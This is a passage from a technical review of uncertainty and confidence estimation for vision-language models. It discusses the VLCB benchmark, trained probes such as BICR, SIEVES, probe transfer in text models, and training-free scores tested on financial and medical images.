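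MME-Finance's images are very different from GQA's and about three times as wide in pixels. The benchmark leaves out three of the dataset's nine categories, 279 of 1,171 questions, because they ask for open-ended explanations with no single correct answer. This matters little to a bank that reads revenue figures off charts, because the remaining questions cover reading text, identifying companies, locating items and doing calculations. But an analyst who asks a model to explain why a share price fell would learn very little from the results.

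LLaVA-in-the-Wild has only 60 questions about 24 images, too few to support much of a conclusion about open dialogue. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 28 right and 32 wrong, so an observed AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83. For the 892 finance questions, the interval for the same AUROC would be about 0.67 to 0.73. Both intervals treat the questions as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The token limit also rules out the long answers that make dialogue different from ordinary question answering.

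The benchmark has three substantial tests on distant material, in medicine, college subjects and finance, and all three use probes trained on GQA. It doesn't test a probe trained on charts and applied to photographs, or one trained on several datasets together, which helped Kamath and colleagues' calibrator on text. The effect of distance is also hard to separate from that of difficulty, since any probe might get a low AUROC on medical images. To separate them, researchers would need a second probe trained on labelled medical answers.

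### What other benchmarks vary

"Unfamiliar data" can also mean a familiar task with worse inputs, or the same task at a different hospital. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the first case with 572 questions from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. The photograph is poor in 150, the question is invalid or subjective in 150, the image doesn't settle the question in 122, and the other 150 are clean. Their AUROC measures how well a score separates problematic inputs from clean ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones, so it isn't comparable with VLCB's. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) also uses worse inputs, degrading documents in 20 controlled ways.

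Wang and colleagues found that answer length can act as a shortcut, and VLCB should check for this too. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, an uncertainty score based on how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, reached only 0.77. The model often declined to answer questions about poor photographs, and refusals tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. None of the eight estimators VLCB compares is a simple length score, yet answer length varies greatly between its test sets. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers average 1.1 words on GQA and 30 words on the dialogue questions, so length might do well on the pooled test set just by identifying the dataset.

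*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case, a change of hospital or clinic. Its models classify a medical image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible diagnoses, rather than by generating an answer, and the confidence is the probability of the chosen diagnosis. The study ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on one dataset and again on other datasets of the same kind of image, for example photographs of the retina from different sources. It measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

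Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06, and none was significantly positive. With only seven methods to rank, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the near-zero average is more informative than the lack of significant correlations. Choosing the method that was best calibrated on the original dataset would have worked about as well as choosing one at random.

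This result strongly supports testing outside the training data, although it comes from a different kind of model and much smaller shifts than the one from photographs to financial charts. But it is also a reason not to treat VLCB as a final answer. If the ranking of methods can change between two sets of retinal photographs, it may well change between VLCB's medical images and those of a particular hospital. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared each new dataset only with the original, so their result doesn't show whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another.

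### What a pass would show about another domain

If a probe trained on GQA ranked answers well and stayed calibrated on all seven test sets, it would be hard to argue that the probe had only learned the quirks of GQA. The probe would also be a better first choice for an untested domain, such as satellite images, than one that had failed on medicine and finance.

The probe would still have no guarantee on satellite images, because adding test sets doesn't make the new questions interchangeable with the old ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' objection to in-distribution tests therefore also applies, though less strongly, to their own benchmark.

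A simple calculation gives a sense of how much weaker. Imagine that VLCB's datasets were a random sample of all the domains where someone might use the probe, and that the probe fails in a share $q$ of them. The chance that it passes $k$ independent tests is

$$(1-q)^k.$$

VLCB has five sources apart from GQA, counting the two versions of MMMU-Pro as one. A probe that fails in 45% of domains would still pass all five about 5% of the time. So passing all five only rules out failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. If only medicine, college subjects and finance count as new domains, the limit rises to 63%.

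These limits are rough, because the datasets are not a random sample. The calculation is too pessimistic if the datasets are harder than typical use, and too optimistic if real uses include stranger material than any public dataset. Having thousands of questions per dataset doesn't help, because more questions make the result for that dataset more precise but give no information about other domains.

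The benchmark's significance tests don't address it either. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compare estimators across 25 combinations of model and random seed, then check the results by resampling the five models. Both procedures keep the datasets fixed, so they help show whether one estimator would beat another on a similar vision-language model, but not whether it would do so on satellite images.

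One clear failure on medical images refutes the claim that a probe works everywhere, which no number of successes could prove. But a failure on college exams needn't worry the bank much if the probe does well on financial charts. The bank should give the finance result far more weight than any average over the seven sets, and then test the probe on some of its own charts, which may differ from the 892 items in the benchmark.

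## The view that a probe can learn a signal that transfers

Some researchers think that hidden states hold a general signal that accompanies correct answers on any subject, and that the right training can make a probe rely on it. Testing a probe on unfamiliar domains can show that it fails there, but not what would make it succeed.

### What four existing probes read

VLCB includes four trained probes that researchers first developed for text models.

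The P(I Know) probe takes the final layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A small neural network turns this state into a score that estimates whether the model will answer correctly.

SAPLMA also reads a single final-layer state, but at the last word of the answer. The original version processed only the statement being judged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted it for images by reading the state after the model has processed the image, question and answer together, because an answer such as "red" can't be judged without the question and the picture.

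InternalInspector reads the model's internal values at the same moment as SAPLMA, but from every layer. It takes each layer's hidden state and the outputs of the layer's two main components, attention and the feed-forward network. It arranges these three sets of values like the colour channels of an image, with one row per layer, and runs an image-recognition network over the result. With 11.3 million parameters, it is the largest of the probes.

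CCPS, an earlier method from Khanmohammadi's group, tests how stable the answer is. For each word of the finished answer, it pushes the final hidden state away from its original value in five steps and records 75 numbers describing the state and how the model's predictions change. The states behind correct answers should be more stable under these pushes. A small classifier, with 21,778 parameters, then turns the numbers into a score.

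P(I Know) lets a system send a question to a person without first generating an answer. For long answers, though, the prompt may contain too little information to predict whether the model will succeed. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to read the hidden state at every step of a written maths solution and to stop the model when success looked unlikely. On competition problems, when 90% of a Qwen2.5 model's answers were withheld, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative they tested. Probing during the answer probably matters less in VLCB, where answers stop at about 50 words, than for a model that reasons about a chart at length.

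### Training against a black image

Khanmohammadi and colleagues introduced their own probe, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), together with VLCB. They designed it around the problem that a model can answer from learned associations without using the image, such as answering "yellow" when asked for the colour of a banana. An ordinary probe is trained only on hidden states produced with the real image, so it has no examples of states to which the image contributes nothing. BICR adds such examples during training, but this does not establish that the trained probe can detect when a model has ignored a real image.

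For each training question, the frozen vision-language model runs twice, once with the real image and once with a completely black image of the same size. The question stays the same. Both runs stop at the last position of the prompt, where P(I Know) also reads, and each gives one final-layer hidden state. The same small classifier $f$ scores both states:

$$c_i = \sigma(f(h_i^{\text{real}})), \qquad b_i = \sigma(f(h_i^{\text{black}})).$$

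Training then minimises a sum of three losses. The main one is the cross-entropy between the real-image score and the correctness label, with a weight $w$ on correct answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[w\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr], \qquad w = \frac{n_-}{n_+}.$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong training answers. The weight stops the more common label from dominating, but it also distorts the scores. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 77.5% of the training questions correctly, so $w$ is 0.29. If this were the only loss, the best score for an answer with a 90% chance of being correct would be 0.72. In effect, the weight trains the probe to give scores that would be calibrated if half of the answers were correct. All the trained probes in VLCB use this weighting, so their calibration on a new dataset may partly depend on how close the model's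 accuracy on that dataset is to 50%.

The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}}$, is the Brier score of the real-image scores. It has no such weight and pulls the scores back towards the true proportions.

The ranking loss brings in the black image. It applies only to questions that the model answered correctly, and it penalises the probe unless the real image earns a higher score than the black one by at least a margin $\gamma$:

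$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (c_i - b_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}.$$

Khanmohammadi and colleagues leave out wrong answers because a wrong answer is wrong whether or not the model used the image. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}.$$

An automated search on the GQA validation questions picks $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for each model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen values averaged $\beta = 0.26$, $\lambda = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.09$.

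Suppose the model answers a question correctly and the probe gives 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one. The gap of 0.05 is below the 0.09 margin, so the ranking loss is $0.09 - 0.05 = 0.04$. If this were the only answer in the calculation, the weighted ranking loss would be 0.008, the weighted Brier loss 0.010 and the cross-entropy 0.065. If the probe gave 0.60 with the black image instead, the gap would exceed the margin and the ranking loss would be zero. If it gave 0.85, the ranking loss would rise to 0.14.

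After training, BICR needs no black image. The vision-language model processes the real image and the question once, and the classifier scores the resulting state. BICR then differs from P(I Know) only in its weights.

The probe could satisfy the ranking loss by learning to recognise black images and giving every such state a low score, without changing its scores for real images. Training one classifier on both views makes it more likely that what the probe learns from black images transfers to real images, but only test results can show whether it does.

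### What the black image adds

The table gives the results for the five trained probes, in percent. Each figure is the mean of the five vision-language models' pooled averages.

| Probe | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BICR | 7.09 | 18.41 | 78.63 |
| P(I Know) | 9.31 | 19.43 | 76.57 |
| InternalInspector | 8.30 | 19.88 | 74.85 |
| SAPLMA | 12.22 | 21.32 | 72.94 |
| CCPS | 15.27 | 27.15 | 63.10 |

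The comparison with P(I Know) is the most informative, because that probe uses the same hidden state, the same type of classifier and the same search for settings. It lacks only the Brier and ranking losses. BICR had the higher AUROC on all five models, by 0.5 points on Gemma-3-27B and up to 3 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. The calibration results were less consistent. On Qwen3-VL-8B, BICR's ECE was 8.9, worse than P(I Know)'s 7.5.

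An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, suggests that most of the gain comes from the ranking loss. Removing it lowered AUROC by 3.32 points to 75.31, while removing the Brier loss lowered it by only 0.61. The version with neither loss reached 75.25, although its training should match that of P(I Know), which reached 76.57. This gap of 1.3 points is unexplained, and it is more than half of BICR's lead over P(I Know). The two losses together add somewhere between 2 and 3.4 points, depending on which of these two scores is used as the baseline.

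For a user with a fixed threshold, the change in the upper scores may matter more. Answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct 77% of the time without the ranking loss and 84% of the time with it, which is close to their average score of 0.85. The bank from the earlier example would see fewer errors among the answers just above its cutoff.

Everyday photographs dominate all of these averages. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave six datasets equal weight, leaving out the 60 dialogue questions, BICR's lead in ranking disappeared, with an AUROC of 68.1 against 68.4 for P(I Know). Its lead in calibration grew, with an ECE of 13.8 against 21.3. The plain probe had therefore learned to rank answers as well as BICR on the average dataset. Away from photographs, the black image seems to make confidence more realistic rather than improve ranking.

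That may also have a less favorable explanation. Black images produce unusual hidden states, and BICR learns to give those states low scores, so it may simply have learned to give lower scores to anything unfamiliar. This would improve calibration in VLCB, where the unfamiliar datasets are also the hard ones, but it would make the scores too low on material that is unfamiliar and easy. VLCB has no such dataset, since its one easy test, POPE, uses familiar photographs.

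Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried replacing the black image on Qwen3-VL-8B with a white, noisy, blurred or scrambled one. AUROC dropped from 0.80 to between 0.68 and 0.72, below the 0.77 that the same probe reached without the ranking loss. Such a large difference between white and black images would be surprising, and the figures for these runs look wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was between 0.51 and 0.54. Random scores would get about 0.69 because 69% of the answers are correct, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 should do better than that. The labels may have switched meaning in these runs, and the experiment is weak evidence that black images in particular are better.

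### Scoring the evidence for an answer

Another approach is to make the model show what it relied on. Rodriguez and Rohrbach first presented such a method in *SIEVES* (April 2026). Their system has a reasoner, which answers the question, and a selector, which scores the answer. The reasoner can zoom in on parts of the image, and the selector receives the resulting crops along with the question, the full image, the written reasoning and the answer.

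The selector is itself a small vision-language model, Gemma-3-4B, with added outputs for three scores: whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer agrees with the crops. The final confidence is a weighted sum,

$$c = 0.6\,c_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,c_{\text{location}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{agreement}}.$$

Training this selector requires a location label and an agreement label in addition to answers marked right or wrong. The location label is 1 if the crops cover, on average, at least 75% of the area of boxes drawn around the relevant objects, and 0 otherwise. The agreement label comes from another vision-language model and is always 0 when the location is wrong. In a check of 200 training examples, human annotators gave the same agreement label 92% of the time.

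SIEVES is a trained estimator that needs no access to the answering model's hidden states, so it isn't a probe in the sense used so far. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained it on one open model's answers to questions about high-resolution photographs and financial documents. They applied it unchanged to answers from that model, Pixel-Reasoner, and from two closed models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. This is one of the few tests of transfer to different answering models as well as different questions.

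The five test benchmarks were new to the selector. V* Bench and HR-Bench-8k contain questions about small details in large photographs, and MME-RealWorld-Lite adds diagrams, tables and satellite images. VizWiz contains questions from blind people, and AdVQA contains questions written to make models answer incorrectly. The table compares SIEVES with a selector of the same size that received the same inputs but was trained only on correctness labels.

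| Benchmark | Error tolerance | Pixel-Reasoner, correctness only | Pixel-Reasoner, SIEVES | Gemini-3-Pro, correctness only | Gemini-3-Pro, SIEVES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V* Bench | 5% | 1.4% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k | 1% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz | 20% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA | 10% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

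SIEVES had the higher coverage in all ten comparisons, and again on all five benchmarks with o3, but the size of the gains is less certain. Rodriguez and Rohrbach show each benchmark at the lowest tolerance where at least one method covers 10% of the answers, and at strict tolerances a few errors can change the result. The largest gap, on V* Bench with Gemini-3-Pro, comes from only 191 questions with five answers each. When the five sets of answers were scored separately, average coverage was 84% for SIEVES and 77% for the simpler selector, and both figures varied widely between sets.

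In an ablation with Pixel-Reasoner, the extra labels improved coverage only on unfamiliar benchmarks, so an in-distribution test would have shown no benefit. On new questions from one of the training datasets, coverage averaged over seven tolerances was 26.7% with correctness labels alone and 26.6% with all three kinds of label. On the five unfamiliar benchmarks, the extra labels raised coverage from 24.1% to 27.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the location labels, since coverage on those benchmarks was still 27.0% without the agreement labels.

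All of these coverage figures use the best threshold for each benchmark, chosen using the test answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also set a threshold in advance, on held-out questions from the training source, and applied it to o3's answers. Each accepted answer earned 1 point if correct and lost 2 if wrong, and withheld answers scored 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per hundred questions and the simpler selector averaged 6.6. Going by o3's accuracy, accepting every answer would have averaged about 7.5 and beaten SIEVES on three of the five benchmarks. The threshold was far too strict where o3 was usually right. SIEVES ranked the answers better than the simpler selector, but the same score meant different things on different benchmarks.

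### Uneven transfer in text models

Experiments on text models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can change the questions without also changing images. In several studies from late 2026, researchers trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, with very different results.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the strongest transfer. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six language models wrote from source passages. Human annotators marked every unsupported statement in the responses. A separate model, the observer, reads the passage, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe on the observer's middle layer predicts whether the response contains anything unsupported. After training on 15,090 responses, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894 on new responses, depending on the observer. Leaving one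 of the six language models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

This is a narrow kind of transfer, since the new writer performed the same tasks as the others. Calibration was less robust than ranking. The ECE was between 0.073 and 0.088 overall but reached 0.121 on individual tasks, where the share of unsupported responses differed. When the researchers accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A user who compresses a model to save memory should therefore test the probe again.

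Judging whether a model has recalled a fact correctly is harder, because the probe has no passage to compare the answer with. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They suspected that ordinary training rewards shortcuts. For instance, if long answers to trivia questions are usually wrong, a probe can do well by measuring length.

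To discourage this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. The training data held equal numbers of all four combinations of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so the probe couldn't predict the label from the answer alone or the added word alone. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of ordinary probes trained to predict correctness directly.

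| Model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

On Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA and worse on both unfamiliar datasets, which is consistent with relying on shortcuts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of probe also read different positions, one at the added word and the other at the end of the answer. Balancing the data also makes shortcuts harder to learn but doesn't rule them out. A flexible classifier could still use answer length by learning that "True" is usually wrong after a long answer and "False" is usually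 right.

How well a probe transfers also seems to depend on the underlying model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the position that P(I Know) and BICR use. Kazei measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome, then tested the probe on another of three question sets without retraining. Probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of this margin, but transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

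Kazei's explanation starts from a control that VLCB lacks, a set of classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its wording, length and topic. With Qwen3-1.7B, on a benchmark Kazei built, a probe of the hidden state beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. That probe had mostly learned which questions were hard. With Llama, the probe's advantage was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA. One possible reason is that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on the Qwen and Gemma models describe no such stage, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

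The contrast may also be partly due to Kazei's method, which compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers before training the probe. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the same degree of compression to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, their probe kept 72% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but no longer did significantly better than chance on PopQA. With 256 numbers, it transferred to PopQA as well as the uncompressed version. Gemma's hidden states may therefore contain a signal that transfers but that a heavily compressed probe can't detect.

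### What the cases that transfer have in common

Estimators transferred best when they had access to the material needed to check the answer. The RAGTruth probe compares a response with the passage that should support it, and SIEVES compares an answer with the part of the image that should show it. This kind of comparison is much the same whatever the subject. A probe for factual recall instead has to find a signal of whether the model can recall the answer, and both Kazei's results and those of Bhandari and colleagues suggest that this signal differs between models and types of question.

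The tests also differ in how much they change. Rathmayr and colleagues changed the model that wrote the responses, Bhandari and colleagues changed the questions, and VLCB changes nearly everything at once. A loss of 0.02 in the mildest of these tests is weak evidence of how a probe would do in the harshest.

Training against shortcuts also seems to help, though the benefits may not appear on the original dataset. The location labels in SIEVES and the balanced labels on Gemma and Llama improved results on unfamiliar data but had no effect, or did slight harm, on familiar data. BICR fits this pattern for calibration but not for ranking, where its advantage came mainly from everyday photographs. No study has varied the evidence available, the distance from the training data and the training labels separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

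Reading a revenue figure off a chart is one of the more favourable cases, because an estimator can check the figure on the page. But coverage so far is low. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the benchmark that includes diagrams and tables, Gemini-3-Pro answered 63% of questions correctly, and SIEVES could accept only 12% of its answers at a 5% error tolerance.

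## The view that scores should need no training data

The main argument for training-free confidence scores is that they have no training distribution for new data to fall outside. The same procedure applies to photographs, scans and charts, and the user needs no labelled answers to begin.

Scores that need no training data are also practical. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) consider them the most realistic option for hospitals, which have to work with a vendor's model and don't control its training. A hospital would have to retrain a probe whenever the vendor replaced the model. Some training-free scores need only the text of the answers, so unlike probes they work on any closed model. Training-free scores also require no labelled answers, whereas Mushtaq and colleagues needed thousands to build their scorer.

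### How the scores work

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The simplest scores use the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Suppose it writes a revenue figure in three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative logarithms of these are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22. Either their average, 0.34, or their maximum, 0.69, can serve as a measure of uncertainty. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token that names the chosen option may be enough.

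Entropy takes account of all the tokens the model could have written at a given position. If token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v).$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

P(True) requires a second run, in which the prompt shows the model its own answer and offers two options, true and false. The score is the probability of "true" divided by the total probability of both options. For self-rated confidence, the model writes a percentage, either alongside the answer or in reply to a second prompt. A prompt ensemble averages the probabilities from several phrasings of the question, since a reliable answer shouldn't depend much on the wording.

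Semantic entropy measures how well repeated answers agree. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose the bank's model reads the same revenue figure ten times. Six answers give €4.2 million, three give €4.8 million and one gives €2.4 million. The semantic entropy is

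$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

If the six matching answers were split evenly among three wordings, such as "€4.2m" and "4.2 million euros", grouping by wording instead of meaning would raise the entropy to 1.56. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten figures match, to 2.30, when all ten differ. It would also be 0 if the model misread the axis the same way all ten times, so the score can't detect a consistent mistake.

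An entropy of 0.90 isn't a probability of being correct. The bank would have to convert it to one before applying a cutoff such as 0.8, and a reliable conversion requires labelled answers.

### What models write about their own confidence

Self-rated confidence needs no conversion, but the ratings are usually too high. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues collected such ratings from various open and closed models in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), though none of those models is still current. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 43% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average rating was about 97%.

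OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while it reasons, did far better, with an accuracy of 56% and an ECE of 0.111. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of visual reasoning improves calibration. That may be right, but they tested only two such models, both closed models from OpenAI. The other, o4-mini, had an ECE of 0.327 on the same problems.

They also gave the models identical content in two forms, for example a function as a graph or as an equation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text. The images were harder for most models to interpret, but the models' confidence didn't fall enough to match. A change in the data can therefore make a score less reliable even when the score needs no training data.

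Better prompts help a little. Xuan and colleagues had the model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365, while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. For an overconfident model, the higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the drop in ECE.

Self-ratings are also too uniform to rank answers well. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.6% of responses from twelve open-weight models contained no readable rating, and that 80.7% of the readable ratings were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. The bank couldn't separate most of those answers with any cutoff, because they have the same score.

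### Answer length and temperature

Seifi and colleagues tested models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC for answers of different lengths and the number of model runs per question. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses how similar answers are to each other instead of sorting them into separate groups. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

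| Score | Runs | Needs token probabilities | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated confidence | 1 | no | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | yes | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | yes | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | no, if it counts answers | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
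| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | no | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Temperature affects entropy so much because a low setting concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09, so it no longer reflects most of the model's uncertainty. Many systems generate answers at a low temperature to make them more predictable, so they need a second run at a higher temperature to get a useful entropy.

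Semantic entropy has difficulty with multiple-choice questions. The ten sampled answers fell into only 1.4 groups on average on one benchmark and 2.3 on another, so many right and wrong answers had the same score. Token entropy instead has difficulty with long answers, because uncertainty about a single token gives little indication of whether the whole answer is correct.

P(True) improves with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for the largest models. But results differ between studies. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Seifi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.72, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues report 0.55 on VLCB. The two studies used different questions and possibly different prompts, so the cause isn't clear. A user would have to test P(True) with their own prompt before relying on it.

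On VLCB, the average AUROC was 0.56 for P(True), 0.60 for prompt ensembles and 0.66 for self-ratings, compared with 0.79 for the best probe, BICR. Prompt ensembles varied especially widely between models, from 0.43 on InternVL3.5-14B to 0.73 on DeepSeek-VL2. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimator needs access to the model's internals. Their results are less clear-cut, because self-ratings beat CCPS, which has this access but scored 0.63. The pooled averages also favour the probes, because they come mostly from everyday photographs like those the probes were trained on.

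Even the best training-free scores leave the analyst many answers to check. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the error tolerance is $r$, a perfect ranking would cover a share $a/(1-r)$ of the answers. At a tolerance of 20%, a perfect ranking would cover 78% of the short answers in Seifi and colleagues' tests and 70% of the long ones. The best score covered 51% and 36%, respectively, even with the threshold chosen using the test answers.

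### Eight scores on medical images

Fazla and colleagues ran the most detailed test on specialised images. They took 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, the dataset that VLCB uses for medicine, with 210 questions for each of eight image types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, tissue slides, other microscope images, retinal photographs and skin photographs. They tested twelve models: nine open general-purpose models, two built for medicine, and one closed model, GPT-4.1-Mini. Each model answered every question ten times in each of up to four option orders, and the most frequent answer counted.

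Three of the eight scores use token probabilities: the average over the answer, the lowest in the answer, and the probability of the token for the chosen option. Two measure agreement among the ten answers, one by semantic entropy and the other by the share that match the most common answer. Two others convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how widely the lists are spread. The last is the entropy of the sampled answers' probabilities.

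The simplest score, the probability of the chosen option, was best at ranking, or statistically tied for best, on 11 of the 12 models. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.675 for the next best score. An AUROC of 0.72 is still modest, and on Molmo-7B the same score was no better than chance, at 0.49.

It was often badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 and 0.53 on the two medical models and 0.40 on GPT-4.1-Mini. These figures depend partly on how the researchers put the scores on a common scale. A negative logarithm has no upper limit, so they divided each score by a value near its maximum on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset. This scaling needed no labels, but it did need questions like those in the test.

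The quality of the scores varied more between types of image than between methods. The scores were best on MRI questions, 69.3% of which Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered correctly. On endoscopy and tissue slides, where its accuracy was 34.2% and 32.3%, the AUROC was below 0.60 for every method and the ECE was about 0.40. Fazla and colleagues conclude that the scores are least informative in the cases where a hospital most needs them.

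Guessing probably explains part of this. Suppose every question has four options, and the model either solves it or guesses at random. A perfect confidence score would separate solved questions from guesses, but it could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. At an accuracy of 69.3%, about 85% of the correct answers would come from solved questions, and the highest possible AUROC would be 0.93. At 32.3%, those figures would fall to about 30% and 0.65. The actual AUROCs are well below these limits, so guessing isn't the only problem, but a better estimator could give only a limited improvement for a model that rarely solves the question.

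The pattern has exceptions. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 across image types in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method, but the correlation was −0.50 for Molmo-7B with the chosen-option score. Each correlation was calculated from only eight points.

### Removing the correct answer

In all of these tests, one of the options is correct. In practice, a doctor's question may have no correct answer on the list, and an analyst may ask for a figure that a chart doesn't show. To simulate this, Fazla and colleagues first added the option "None of the options is correct" while keeping the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and calibration changed little. They then replaced the correct answer with the new option, which made "none" the right choice, and accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

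The next table shows the effect of the replacement on five of the models. The two uncertainty columns give the change in average uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Uncertainty, chosen option | Uncertainty, agreement among answers | AUROC of chosen option, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 | 0.72, 0.60 |
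| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.64, 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 14.9% | +5.5 | +3.9 | 0.66, 0.44 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | +0.9 | 0.58, 0.41 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | −3.5 | 0.49, 0.18 |

For most models, uncertainty barely changed while accuracy fell sharply. A hospital that watched only the average score would see almost no sign of the drop. The exception is agreement among answers on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where uncertainty rose by 11.3 points as accuracy fell by 15.6, and the ECE grew by only 0.025. One favourable case among twelve models is not much to rely on, but it shows that the failure isn't inevitable.

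The ranking also got worse. On the last three models in the table, wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The right answer was now always "none", which these models seldom chose and probably gave low confidence when they did. A threshold would therefore have discarded many of the few right answers and kept the confident wrong ones. This reversal did not involve a probe or a training set.

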